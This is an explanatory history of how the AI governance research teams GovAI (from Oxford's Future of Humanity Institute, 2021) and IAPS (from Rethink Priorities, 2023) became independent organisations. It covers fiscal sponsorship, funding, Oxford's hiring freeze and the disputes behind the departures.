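# How two AI governance teams left their hosts: the Centre for the Governance of AI (2021) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (2023)

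## The two teams and what a host does for them

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) are nonprofit research organisations that work on AI governance, which is the study and design of the rules, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Both advise governments and AI companies and run fellowships for newcomers to the field. Each began as a team inside a larger organisation. GovAI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, until it left in 2021 to become a nonprofit. IAPS was the AI Governance and Strategy (AIGS) team of Rethink Priorities (RP), a US research charity that works on many causes, until it became a think tank under its own name in 2023.

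A team's host is the larger body that employs it, holds its money and is legally responsible for it. In a spinout, the team leaves its host and becomes an organisation with its own name and leadership, which may not yet be a separate legal entity. Neither GovAI in 2021 nor IAPS in 2023 became a separate legal entity straight away. Both relied on fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity lets a project operate under its legal status, holds its funds and usually runs its payroll.

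The two organisations use "spinout" more narrowly, for the later legal step. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) uses it for the separation from a fiscal sponsor in 2024, and IAPS's *Finance Manager* (2026), a job advert, uses it for a separation planned for summer 2026.

### The hosts and their main funder

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years, but it lasted nineteen. Its philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked on very large questions, such as how humanity might go extinct and what moral claims digital minds might have. AI governance was a modest part of this work, and is one of twelve headings in the list of key papers on the website FHI left behind.

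FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which administered its hiring, grants and contracts. FHI had its own name, director and donors, but it needed the Faculty's consent to recruit or raise money, and the Faculty withheld that consent from 2020.

RP is younger and very different. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded it in 2018 as a two-person operation. By 2023, it expected to have 75 employees and 30 contractors soon, plus 25 people working on projects it sponsored, according to a review it posted on the EA Forum. Its animal welfare team was the first to grow large, and RP was known for work on whether shrimps and insects can suffer. The review included plans for six research teams, among them the AIGS team and teams working on global health, existential security (reducing threats to humanity's survival), surveys, and comparing causes.

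Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. FHI's researchers helped develop its ideas, and both teams drew many of their staff and donors from its community. The EA Forum is that community's discussion site. When GovAI announced that it was leaving Oxford, it addressed the announcement to "the EA community".

The two teams had very different hosts but shared a major funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is the largest funder in their field and also came out of this movement. Open Philanthropy was itself once hosted by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, described their legal separation, which took effect in June 2017 after more than a year of preparation. GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022,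 according to the EA Forum reference entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The other two funders listed there had given a little over $770,000 between them. Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $2,916,898 to IAPS for salaries and other running costs. It remains a large funder of AI safety work under its new name. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, listed among its grantees Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant.

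### Four legal positions

An organisation has to sign a research team's lease, bank its grants and issue its employment contracts. Which organisation does this depends on the team's legal position. Four positions cover every arrangement GovAI and IAPS have had. The table shows how powers are usually divided in each, though individual agreements vary.

| Legal position | Signs contracts and holds grants | Sets pay and approves hires | Answers for publications | GovAI | IAPS |
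|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group inside a university faculty | The university | The university, largely through the faculty | The authors; the university as their employer | At its start, 2018 | Never |
| Department of a charity | The charity | The charity's management | The charity, under its own name | Never | At its start, as RP's AIGS team |
| Fiscally sponsored project | The sponsor | The project chooses people; the sponsor employs them and sets the limits on pay | The project in public; the sponsor's board in law | At the spinout, 2021, and until 2024 | At the spinout, 2023, and still in May 2026 |
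| Independent charity | The charity itself | Its own director and board | The charity itself, through its own board | Now, since 2024 | Planned for summer 2026 |

A group inside a university usually has no separate legal existence. Funders make grants to the university for the group's use, and the university's pay scales apply to the group's staff. In return, the group gets an academic name and the usual academic freedom to publish, since by custom a paper represents its authors' views and not their employer's. GovAI was a centre within an institute within a faculty, and decisions about it could come from the top of the university. According to GovAI's 2021 account, the university ruled out a dual appointment for GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, when he took a post at the AI company DeepMind, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on that appointment. When GovAI announced the new nonprofit,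 it had to describe the likely role of five FHI colleagues in it as "pending university approval".

A department of a charity has fewer layers of authority above it. RP's management hired for the AIGS team, and RP's board was responsible for a paper on computer-chip exports just as it was for one on insect farming. The team published under RP's name and could draw on RP's track record, though that record was largely in other subjects.

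Fiscal sponsorship is harder to picture, partly because the term covers both a narrow service and a very broad one. The clearest example of the narrow kind comes from outside AI governance. SPARC (2025), a coalition that promotes open access to research, had set itself up as a nonprofit but was still waiting for the US tax authority to approve it as a charity under section 501(c)(3). Some funders would pay only organizations that already had that status, so SPARC contracted with another nonprofit whose only role was to hold the money.

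GovAI and IAPS had the broad kind. In 2022, before IAPS existed, RP set up a Special Projects team to handle hiring, payroll, finance, events and communications for other people's projects. By its 2023 review, RP had sponsored nine, including Epoch, which forecasts AI progress, and Apollo Research, which works on detecting deception by AI systems. When RP's own AIGS team became IAPS, RP gave it the kind of support it already gave outside projects.

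A sponsor of this kind also takes on legal risk. US tax law bars a 501(c)(3) charity from backing candidates for office and limits how much it may lobby. A sponsored project's actions generally count as the sponsor's own, so the sponsor's board has an obvious reason to take an interest in a team that writes about pending legislation.

GovAI's first sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, which GovAI thanked for "temporary fiscal sponsorship" when it relaunched. Later documents call the same charity by its new name, Effective Ventures (EV). The Charity Commission's register entry for England and Wales, *Governance EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*, lists "Centre for Effective Altruism" as the charity's previous name. By the time 80,000 Hours, a careers charity also housed by EV, published *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*, EV meant a pair of legal entities, one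 of them American. They housed several effective altruism projects, one of which had taken over the name Centre for Effective Altruism.

Under EV, GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, took most decisions, but EV's trustees held overall authority. GovAI also had its own advisory board, which was to become its governing board after independence. GovAI wrote on its governance page that it was committed to following the board's recommendations, "although they are not yet binding". This formal arrangement doesn't show how often EV's trustees used their authority, and a power that is never used may do little to hinder a project.

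IAPS's formal arrangement looks much the same. RP's operations department meets its needs, and IAPS is accountable to RP's board. Rethink Priorities' *Benefits and Perks* (2025), a sheet for IAPS staff, describes RP as the body that "legally supports" IAPS, and RP provides the health insurance and parental leave it lists. RP's support appears to have extended to finance, since IAPS was advertising for a finance manager as its "first dedicated finance hire" in January 2026, more than two years after its launch. Yet IAPS had its own public identity and leaders. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* announced an executive director who came from the White House National Security Council and the State Department, and said that Wildeford, a co-founder of both RP and IAPS, was moving to chief strategy officer.

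The two spinouts therefore differed legally. GovAI moved from a university to a charity, which brought a new employer and a new set of rules. IAPS kept the host it had. In tax-filing text reproduced in Impala's *Rethink Priorities* profile, RP says that in 2023 its AI Governance and Strategy Department "launched into a new think tank", and Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* also describes IAPS as launched by RP. The same charity held the money and the same board oversaw the team before and after the change. The team had a new name on its reports, new leaders, and a new way of presenting itself to the officials it hoped to advise. IAPS's first years therefore offer little evidence of what legal independence does for a think tank.

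GovAI's break was less complete in practice than in law. At the relaunch it occupied the same Oxford building as FHI, and GovAI's acting director, Garfinkel, was still a research fellow and head of the AI governance team at FHI.

An independent charity answers only to regulators and the courts, and it must provide for itself whatever its host used to provide. GovAI became independent in 2024. It now consists of a US 501(c)(3) organisation and a British nonprofit company that the US body wholly controls, each with its own staff and directors, and a formal board has replaced the advisory board. GovAI hired operations staff to take over what EV had done, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records a first audit and the hiring of a general counsel. Giving What We Can (2024), another former EV project, became independent in August 2024, about eight months after announcing its plan to do so. It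 listed a governance structure that better fitted its mission among the benefits, though this was its own assessment, made when it announced that the move was complete.

IAPS's present position is less certain. The January 2026 advert promised separation that summer, with legal entities in both the US and the UK. This had not yet happened in May, when the site footer under O'Brien's *After Mythos* (2026), a policy post dated 14 May, still described IAPS as a project that RP sponsors. Two later recruitment notices with September application deadlines, IAPS's *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate* (2026) and IAPS's *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, name no sponsor. The separation may have been complete by then, but the recruiter could equally have left out a line of legal text, so May 2026 is the last date at which IAPS's status is clear.

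### Chronology

- **2016:** Researchers at Yale University form the Global Politics of AI Research Group.
- **2017:** The Governance of AI Program begins at Oxford.
- **2018:** GovAI succeeds both, as part of FHI. Davis and Wildeford found RP in the same year.
- **2021:** GovAI leaves Oxford and continues under fiscal sponsorship.
- **2023:** RP's AIGS team becomes IAPS, with RP as its sponsor.
- **2024:** FHI closes on 16 April. GovAI separates from EV during the year.

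Other accounts give different dates for some of these events, mostly because they count different things. The EA Forum entry dates GovAI's independence to June 2021, which is right if that means independence from Oxford. If it means having no host, GovAI is right to call 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation. The 2021 announcement gives 2018 as the year GovAI was founded. At the start of 2026, Garfinkel wrote that it had been founded ten years before, counting from the Yale group he had helped to start.

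## 2016 to 2021: AI governance research inside Oxford

### From Yale to Oxford

Allan Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science at Yale University, studied why countries go to war before he turned to AI. The podcast episode *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) introduced him as a scholar of why war has declined and of how reputation and honour drive states into it. The research group that formed at Yale in 2016 applied this kind of thinking to AI.

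FHI's researchers had reached the same subject by another route. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that machines far more capable than people could be very hard to control, and FHI had hired technical researchers to work on the problem. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, recalls what worried them next. Even if somebody found out how to build safe AI, companies and governments would still have to use the method. Three FHI authors had already modelled one reason they might not: when the winner of a race takes everything, the competitors have an incentive to hurry and skimp on safety. This was a political problem, and political science was not one of FHI's main disciplines. (Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires. He warns readers that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.)

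Dafoe moved from Yale to Oxford in stages, and Yale held some of the money for the early work in Oxford. *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*, a grant record from Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, Good Ventures, lists two gifts to Yale in July 2017 totaling $299,320. They paid for two full-time research assistants, and for Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance while he did part of the work at FHI over the following year. A second grant, the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme*, provided $276,000 and still listed Dafoe at Yale.

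FHI launched its Governance of AI Program in 2017 with Dafoe as its head. By May 2018 he was calling it a centre, and he told Wiblin and Harris that "almost a dozen of us" worked there. That figure presumably included affiliates and support staff, since GovAI's annual report for 2018 counted five full-time researchers. The same report said the new name was meant to signal past and planned growth. According to Sandberg, the group eventually became the largest team in FHI, which had about 40 staff at its peak just before the pandemic.

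### What the group wrote, and for whom

The group's first task was to tell other researchers what there was to study. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out a research agenda, which he had first drafted in July 2017 and issued as version 1.0 in August 2018. He described its three parts to Wiblin and Harris while he was still writing it:

- **The technical landscape** covers trends in AI, the strategic properties of advanced systems and how difficult it is to make them safe.
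- **AI politics** covers how companies, governments and the public pursue their interests as they understand them, and how to avoid the worst results.
- **AI governance** covers what people should build if they do manage to cooperate, including global institutions and the values behind them.

The agenda was for academics and would-be academics, few of whom were in the field at first. According to the Future of Life Institute's grant summary, the need to design institutions for advanced AI "has so far inspired very little academic work". Dafoe thought the field was about two years behind technical AI safety, because AI researchers had noticed the problem before social scientists.

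*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had a wider readership, and more than 50 news outlets covered it, including the BBC and The New York Times. It grew out of a workshop that FHI organised in 2017. Miles Brundage was the lead author, with many co-authors from other organisations, though GovAI says that it and FHI incubated and largely prepared the report. The report surveyed the security threats that could arise from harmful uses of AI and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and mitigate them, which made it most useful to governments, security specialists and AI developers.

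Jeffrey Ding wrote for people who make or follow policy on China. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) he compared the Chinese government's AI strategy with its earlier science and technology plans, and linked its policies to drivers of AI development such as hardware, data and talented scientists. He also built an index of countries' AI potential and used it to measure China's. Sandberg judged that the report debunked several common misconceptions about competition between the US and China. The report led to invitations to speak. Ding lectured to policy circles in Washington, and in 2019 he and Helen Toner testified to the US Congress about AI in China, according to GovAI's annual report for that year. By then more than 6,000 people subscribed to his newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI.

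Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors, including Dafoe, proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to giving away a substantial part of their profits if AI ever brought them an extremely large share of the world economy. The idea is attractive because companies give up little by promising profits they think unlikely, but would have a lot to lose if they waited until they had them. In its annual report for 2020, GovAI credited the project with inspiring the Shared Prosperity Initiative of the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies and nonprofits.

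Most of these claims about reach come from GovAI itself, and press coverage is a poor measure of influence on policy. An invitation to testify is better evidence, since it shows that legislators wanted to hear from the researcher. Dafoe had spoken at a hearing of the European Parliament's security and defence subcommittee by the end of 2018. GovAI also led a joint submission on AI standards to the US government in 2019 and sent the European Commission recommendations on its AI white paper in 2020. So GovAI had an audience in government while it was still part of a philosophy faculty, though it produced more academic papers than advice to governments.

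### What Oxford gave

Oxford's name helped, because a political scientist with a new and slightly odd subject is easier to take seriously as an Oxford academic than as the head of an unknown nonprofit. After FHI closed, Pablo (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, shared Sandberg's report on the EA Forum, and commenters argued about whether Oxford had lent prestige to FHI or the reverse. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run FHI's programme for early-career researchers, thought that FHI had borrowed prestige from Oxford and benefited significantly, and that Oxford would in the long run get back more than it had lent. That seems about right for GovAI too, which had hardly any track record in 2017.

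Oxford also gave FHI room for its unusual interests, which Bostrom thought were safe from ridicule among scholars in gowns. In a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints, Bostrom complained of a thousand meetings, emails and rules, then added that "in this magisterial inefficiency / there are spaces and hiding places". He also protected FHI's researchers by giving them no teaching duties and, over time, less pressure to publish in the usual academic places. Dafoe's team could spend time on a field that scarcely existed because FHI didn't require it to justify that field to other disciplines.

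Oxford also gave the team doctoral students, whom an independent think tank would have found hard to replace because it can't award doctorates. FHI began a scholarship programme in 2018 for students taking the DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. When it announced a large donation that year, it promised full funding for up to eight graduate students, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records a further $939,263 in February 2020. GovAI drew on these students. Jade Leung, who also managed projects for the team, finished GovAI's first DPhil thesis in 2019, on how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each technology matured. Ben Garfinkel, later GovAI's director, joined as a DPhil scholar that year.

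In the annual reports for 2019 and 2020, Dafoe called Oxford a "rich intellectual environment" and named the politics and computer science departments and the new institute for AI ethics as increasingly productive connections. In a University of Oxford profile, *Showing articles associated with Allan Dafoe*, he praised the university as a place to bring disciplines together and said that his programme had political scientists, philosophers, physicists, engineers and lawyers. Such praise is to be expected in a host's own publicity and in reports that funders read, but GovAI did bring visitors to Oxford, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, who both spoke at its public events in 2019.

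### How a grant reached FHI

FHI could win a donor's support and still be unable to use the money. Former staff have described the process in pieces, so the order of the steps is partly a reconstruction. First the donor had to approve the grant, then the university had to accept it, and then the money had to reach FHI's account inside the Faculty of Philosophy. Only then could FHI spend it, which for a research institute mostly meant hiring people, and hiring again depended on the Faculty.

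One grant failed at the second step, acceptance by the university. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, FHI researchers ran a project that forecast the pandemic's course, produced analysis for officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the project's leader, Jan Kulveit, wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave, and that a philanthropic funder offered to pay. Accepting the money through the university proved too difficult, partly because Kulveit would have spent it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Ough does not mention GovAI playing any part in this.

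In the best-known case, the donor and the university had both approved a small grant, but it then took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account within the Faculty. FHI's administrators jokingly defined one "Oxford" as the work of reading and writing 308 emails. Carrick Flynn wrote in the discussion under Pablo's post that the emails were his and the number was accurate. Flynn belonged to the governance programme when it began and co-wrote the windfall clause. But he also did office work for FHI as a whole, and neither he nor Sandberg says what the grant was for, so the case is evidence about FHI as a whole rather than the governance programme specifically.

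In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a series of awards to FHI worth up to £13.4 million over three years. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced the funding that October as the largest donation in the Faculty's history, with £6 million up front and further money earmarked for recruiting staff. Sandberg says that a large part remained unspent because the Faculty at first had too little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze it.

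Some of the money that FHI failed to spend may never have left the donor. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the committed amount, last updated in January 2021, as $12,250,810, with the remainder "conditional on successful hiring". At about $1.30 to the pound, the committed amount is roughly £9.4 million, or 70 percent of the maximum. An anonymous commenter on the EA Forum assumed that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020, but these terms make that doubtful. They also meant that FHI could lose its claim on the salary money for a post that stayed empty.

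This case did affect GovAI directly. Open Philanthropy named the governance programme among the largest parts of the award, which was meant to help it keep and attract staff. GovAI's annual report for 2018 cited the award when describing its own growth. Nobody has published a breakdown showing how much of the unspent money was GovAI's.

Donors avoided the Faculty by giving through outside charities. Open Philanthropy gave FHI $400,000 for administration and operations through Effective Ventures, the charity that later sponsored GovAI. *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's database of grant records, lists about $17,000 for GovAI alone from the first half of 2021, with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) as the receiving charity. BERI provides university research groups with services that their universities find awkward to supply. When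 it funded BERI to help a group at Berkeley, Open Philanthropy remarked that academic institutions often have difficulty spending flexibly on technical and administrative support. Part of FHI's trouble was therefore common to universities, and the 308 emails may only have been a severe example.

### How a hire went through

GovAI's first fellowship, in the summer of 2019, drew more than 250 applications for five places. GovAI had already written in an annual report in 2018 that it was working with FHI's operations team to expand its "hiring pipeline capacity" and keep up with demand. This is the clearest evidence from the time that recruitment limited GovAI. The report contains no criticism of the Faculty, but an annual report is an unlikely place to criticise one's employer.

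The first obstacle to hiring was the Faculty's limited capacity to run recruitment, and the second was the candidate's discipline. Sandberg writes of FHI as a whole, without naming anyone, that senior hires whose home subject belonged to another faculty were "nearly impossible to arrange". This rule, or habit, was probably especially awkward for GovAI, which needed political scientists, economists and lawyers more than philosophers. An exception was possible, since Dafoe was a political scientist and held a post as a senior research fellow at FHI, with the title of associate professor.

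Candidates then faced an appointment panel. In FHI's early years these panels included Faculty members from outside the institute, and Sandberg says that some hires needed work that these outside members could understand. He also says, without giving dates, that FHI could not hire anybody without a conventional academic background, meaning a postdoctoral post at an elite university. In some instances this practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. Sandberg himself, though, got the job around the start of 2006 after explaining some neuroscience to the Faculty's assessors and mentioning that he could design websites. FHI was tiny then, and perhaps nobody minded much. None of the documented cases involves a panel rejecting an identified GovAI candidate.

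FHI usually hired people on contracts of only two or three years, because dismissing somebody from the university was close to impossible. Sandberg roughly estimated that it offered extensions to only about 30 percent of the people it hired. He thought this let FHI take chances on unusual people. In the EA Forum discussion, the philosopher Richard Y Chappell replied that short contracts also keep out mid-career academics, who won't give up a permanent job for a temporary one, particularly if they have families. The short contracts may therefore explain some of FHI's difficulty in hiring senior people.

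Before the freeze, the Faculty's procedures slowed GovAI's growth and made it more laborious, but didn't stop it. GovAI grew from five core researchers in 2018 to nine in 2020 and gathered a network of affiliates, who mostly had posts elsewhere. Affiliates paid by another institution presumably didn't need a full Faculty appointment, so the network would have been an easy way to bring in other disciplines.

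Administrators bore much of the burden. Ough reports that Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles at FHI, sometimes worked 22 hours in a day. Flynn confirmed from his own time there that such hours occurred. He praised his colleagues for keeping FHI going, but wrote that the work had terrible consequences for their health, families and sometimes careers, and that he didn't want others to copy them.

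### The freeze

According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute and Sandberg's report, the Faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". Ough puts the hiring freeze in late 2020 and attributes it to "the university". These accounts are compatible, because the Faculty is part of the university. The insiders who had to deal with the freeze name the Faculty, so the Faculty most likely imposed it towards the end of 2020.

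Relations had been getting worse before that. Several former staff told Ough the decline began when a new faculty chair took over in 2018. Bostrom said he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when rules and procedures were multiplying. At some point FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff said the request was badly received.

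Ough describes occasional thaws in the freeze, which FHI had to negotiate, and Good Ventures lists a 2021 grant of $3,121,861 to FHI, paid through the university, for its early-career researcher programmes. GovAI's annual report for 2020 mentioned no trouble. It invited readers to ask about jobs and said applications for its fellowship should open in spring 2021. Either GovAI expected an exception or it preferred to keep the problem private. In both cases, a team that wanted to grow quickly was in a poor position, because each new researcher might now depend on a separate negotiation that FHI could lose.

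Universities normally want grants, and Chappell, an academic philosopher, called a departmental freeze on fundraising "extremely unusual". Every former FHI employee whom Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and the measures around it were meant to stifle the institute's work. They were well placed to describe the effects but had much less access to the Faculty's reasons, and Ough found nobody in the Faculty who would explain them. Asterisk, which published Ough's article, discloses in it that the magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy.

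### Who was to blame

Flynn concluded that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Bostrom complained more about temperament. He told Ough that the Faculty was used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another after 40 years, while FHI wanted to be able to change its research plans and hire accordingly.

Most of the case against FHI comes from people who worked there. In a section of his report headed "Where we failed", Sandberg says that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable, long-term relationship with the Faculty. Several times its staff made serious missteps when writing to other parts of the university, because they misjudged how readers would react. He also thinks that FHI kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. These admissions deserve weight because Sandberg was loyal to FHI and had reason to put the blame elsewhere.

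Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the Faculty on FHI's behalf for four years before leaving to run a similar centre at Cambridge, went further. In the discussion under Pablo's post, he wrote that he would expect Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship to be the biggest single cause of the outcome. He believed he had partly repaired relations with the Faculty, at least for a time, and that the administrative overload could certainly have been fixed in those years. Instead, he thought, FHI praised its staff for working absurd hours. His account is good evidence that the relationship was once manageable but weaker evidence about 2020, because his experience predates GovAI and he allowed that hostility on both sides may have made repair impossible later.

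Some of the friction was over small things. The Faculty criticized FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Ough heard that FHI had bought a visitor a SIM card and forgotten to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay a monthly bill. These problems wouldn't justify a hiring freeze by themselves, but a small administrative office that repeatedly had to fix them for an institute larger than its host faculty might well decide that the institute should stop growing.

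Owen Cotton-Barratt addressed his criticism to Bostrom himself. He resigned in August 2021 and shared his resignation letter with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read it, says that Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put little effort into communicating with staff. According to the letter, Bostrom harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the Faculty. Bostrom thought it well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and estimated that it set FHI back by about a year in its dealings with the administration. The letter came too late to have caused the freeze, but it shows that a senior colleague inside FHI shared part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's diagnosis.

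The quarrels stemmed from a disagreement about what counts as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". By the Faculty's standard, GovAI was an odd fit. Its best-known early publications were reports it issued itself. When its members published in good journals, these were often international relations journals, such as *International Organization* and *Security Studies*, which do little for a philosophy department's standing. The Faculty carried the administrative load of a growing team whose successes mostly counted in other subjects, so its limits on the team's growth need not have been spiteful.

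Oxford has said very little. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received the short statement it had issued when FHI closed in 2024. In it, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that it recognises FHI's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom reported a more specific reason, that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him. Both explanations concern the closure, not the freeze that came more than three years earlier.

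The Faculty's motives therefore remain uncertain. FHI's neglect of the relationship and the Faculty's slow procedures probably made each other worse, and by 2020 neither side trusted the other enough to fix the problem. Dafoe's team had little control over any of this, because Bostrom ran the institute and the Faculty ran the hiring. GovAI would have come under the same freeze even if its own dealings with the Faculty had been faultless.

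## 2021: the Centre for the Governance of AI leaves Oxford

### A job at DeepMind

GovAI announced the move in June 2021 in a short EA Forum post, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Allan Dafoe had the opportunity to take a senior role at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The university told GovAI that he could not hold a dual appointment at DeepMind and Oxford, and that the centre's status at Oxford depended on his having one, so GovAI would stop being an Oxford centre if he took the job. GovAI decided to become a nonprofit that he could still help to lead.

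GovAI didn't explain the refusal, which was probably narrower than a ban on outside work. Ben Garfinkel ran the new nonprofit while he was still a research fellow at FHI, presumably with the university's consent, since GovAI had written in June that he would need it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at Oxford, has since listed Dafoe as a visiting fellow in its website profile *Allan Dafoe*, which gives his job as a director at Google DeepMind. A visiting fellow doesn't run a research centre, so this hardly shows that Oxford changed its mind. The difficulty in 2021 may have been specifically with a company's employee running one.

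Some of the money to set up the nonprofit came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the effective altruism community. GovAI had asked for $257,000 to pay for three months of Markus Anderljung's time while he set up the organisation, legal and other expenses, and the salaries of the first two hires. Another funder covered $80,000, and the fund gave the remaining $177,000 in summer 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021).

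In its application, GovAI mainly proposed to build up the field. The nonprofit would maintain a community of scholars and practitioners, hold conferences, and award scholarships and prizes, and it might also make grants. Meanwhile, according to Bergal and colleagues, the AI governance researchers at FHI were forming a research group led by Garfinkel. Under this division of work, much of the research would have stayed in Oxford. GovAI had abandoned the division by October, when it relaunched with research as its main activity.

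### Two accounts of the cause

In his history of FHI, Sandberg gives a different reason for the departure. He writes twice that GovAI left to escape bureaucracy, blaming the Faculty's administration in one passage and the university in general in the other. He doesn't mention DeepMind in either.

GovAI's account is more credible on the order of events. The people arranging the move published it at the time, and it included a statement about the university's conduct that the university could have disputed. Asya Bergal, who wrote up the Long-Term Future Fund's grant, also attributed the move to Dafoe's DeepMind role, which prevented him from heading the centre within the university. This is weaker support than it looks, because she was working from GovAI's application and the fund showed its reports to grantees before publishing them.

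Sandberg was writing three years later, in the year FHI closed, and he blames bureaucracy for most of what went wrong in the institute's last years. He was a colleague of Dafoe's team but not a member. He would have known what people at FHI complained about, but he had less reason to remember exactly what prompted another team to leave.

On the other hand, GovAI had good reasons to be tactful in June 2021. Five FHI colleagues still needed the university's approval to take part in the nonprofit, and at least one of them was going to keep his Oxford post. It was a bad time to complain about the Faculty's hiring freeze, so we can't infer much from GovAI's failure to mention it. GovAI did say that it had already considered the benefits of a nonprofit, "particularly due to much lower administrative overhead", and that most of its members were based at other universities, companies and think tanks.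 The point about overhead is a politer version of what Sandberg says.

Some of GovAI's research funding already bypassed Oxford, which suggests that the overhead was a real concern. Open Philanthropy had given GovAI $450,000 for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher, and had paid it through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) instead of the university. This was probably the support that Open Philanthropy elsewhere dates to May 2020, some months before the freeze. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $253,000 through BERI, from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, for Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart to work on AI governance with GovAI. Both were in GovAI's core team by October.

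GovAI had also spread beyond Oxford. When it relaunched, it named eighteen affiliates, compared with a core team of ten that included Dafoe and Garfinkel. Oxford's name may have helped attract the affiliates, but most were employed elsewhere and had little need for an Oxford faculty to administer their work.

GovAI probably wouldn't have left in 2021 if DeepMind had never offered Dafoe a job. FHI faced the same Faculty and the same freeze, and it stayed until the university closed it. Ough reports that FHI's senior staff discussed leaving but were reluctant to lose their association with Oxford. He also points out that the Global Priorities Institute, a comparable body that was "more academically legible", survived the same Faculty's bureaucracy. GovAI had got no further than considering a nonprofit to support the AI governance community, and such a nonprofit could easily have existed alongside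 an Oxford centre.

It is less clear that the refusal alone would have made GovAI leave if Oxford had been easy to work in. Losing centre status forced only Dafoe out of the university. Garfinkel's new group at FHI shows that researchers could stay, and GovAI could have continued as an ordinary FHI team under him. Instead it had to find a sponsor, recruit a board and raise its own money, which was a lot of work if the only aim was to keep Dafoe as a part-time leader. Leaving makes much more sense for a team that already wanted to hire and spend more freely, and whose members were mostly elsewhere.

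The job offer and the refusal therefore explain why GovAI left in 2021, while the overhead and the scattered community explain why it chose to become a nonprofit rather than find a new director. Sandberg is right about an important motive but leaves out what triggered the departure. The evidence on motive is weaker than the evidence on timing because almost all of it comes from GovAI and its former colleagues. In its 2021 annual report, posted in January 2022, GovAI again mentioned flexibility in hiring, fundraising and operations, this time as a significant result of leaving. But GovAI had already named lower overhead in June, before it could have benefited from the saving, which suggests that it didn't come up with this reason only in hindsight.

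### From plan to organisation

On 28 October 2021, GovAI wrote on X, "Today, we're relaunching as a nonprofit." It posted a longer account on the EA Forum the next day. Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux had spent several months on the practical work, which included a new website, a new management structure, and the legal and financial arrangements.

The most important of these was the sponsorship by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Donors now paid that charity, so GovAI's grants and hires no longer had to go through the university and the Faculty. GovAI still answered to another organisation's trustees, but no longer to a faculty with its own subject to look after. The sponsorship lasted until 2024, continuing through the charity's difficulties after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

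GovAI reported that it had raised $3.8 million in 2021 to pay for its work "in the coming years". This was nearly fifteen times what it had applied for that summer, although that request was only meant to cover the first few months. About two thirds of the money seems to have come from a two-year grant of $2,537,600 that Open Philanthropy paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy dates its support to December 2021, after the relaunch. Jaan Tallinn gave $591,000 by the same route, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). If both grants count towards the total, along with the Long-Term Future Fund's $177,000, about half a million dollars came from other donors. GovAI thanked two other donors, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and one who gave through an organisation called Effective Giving.

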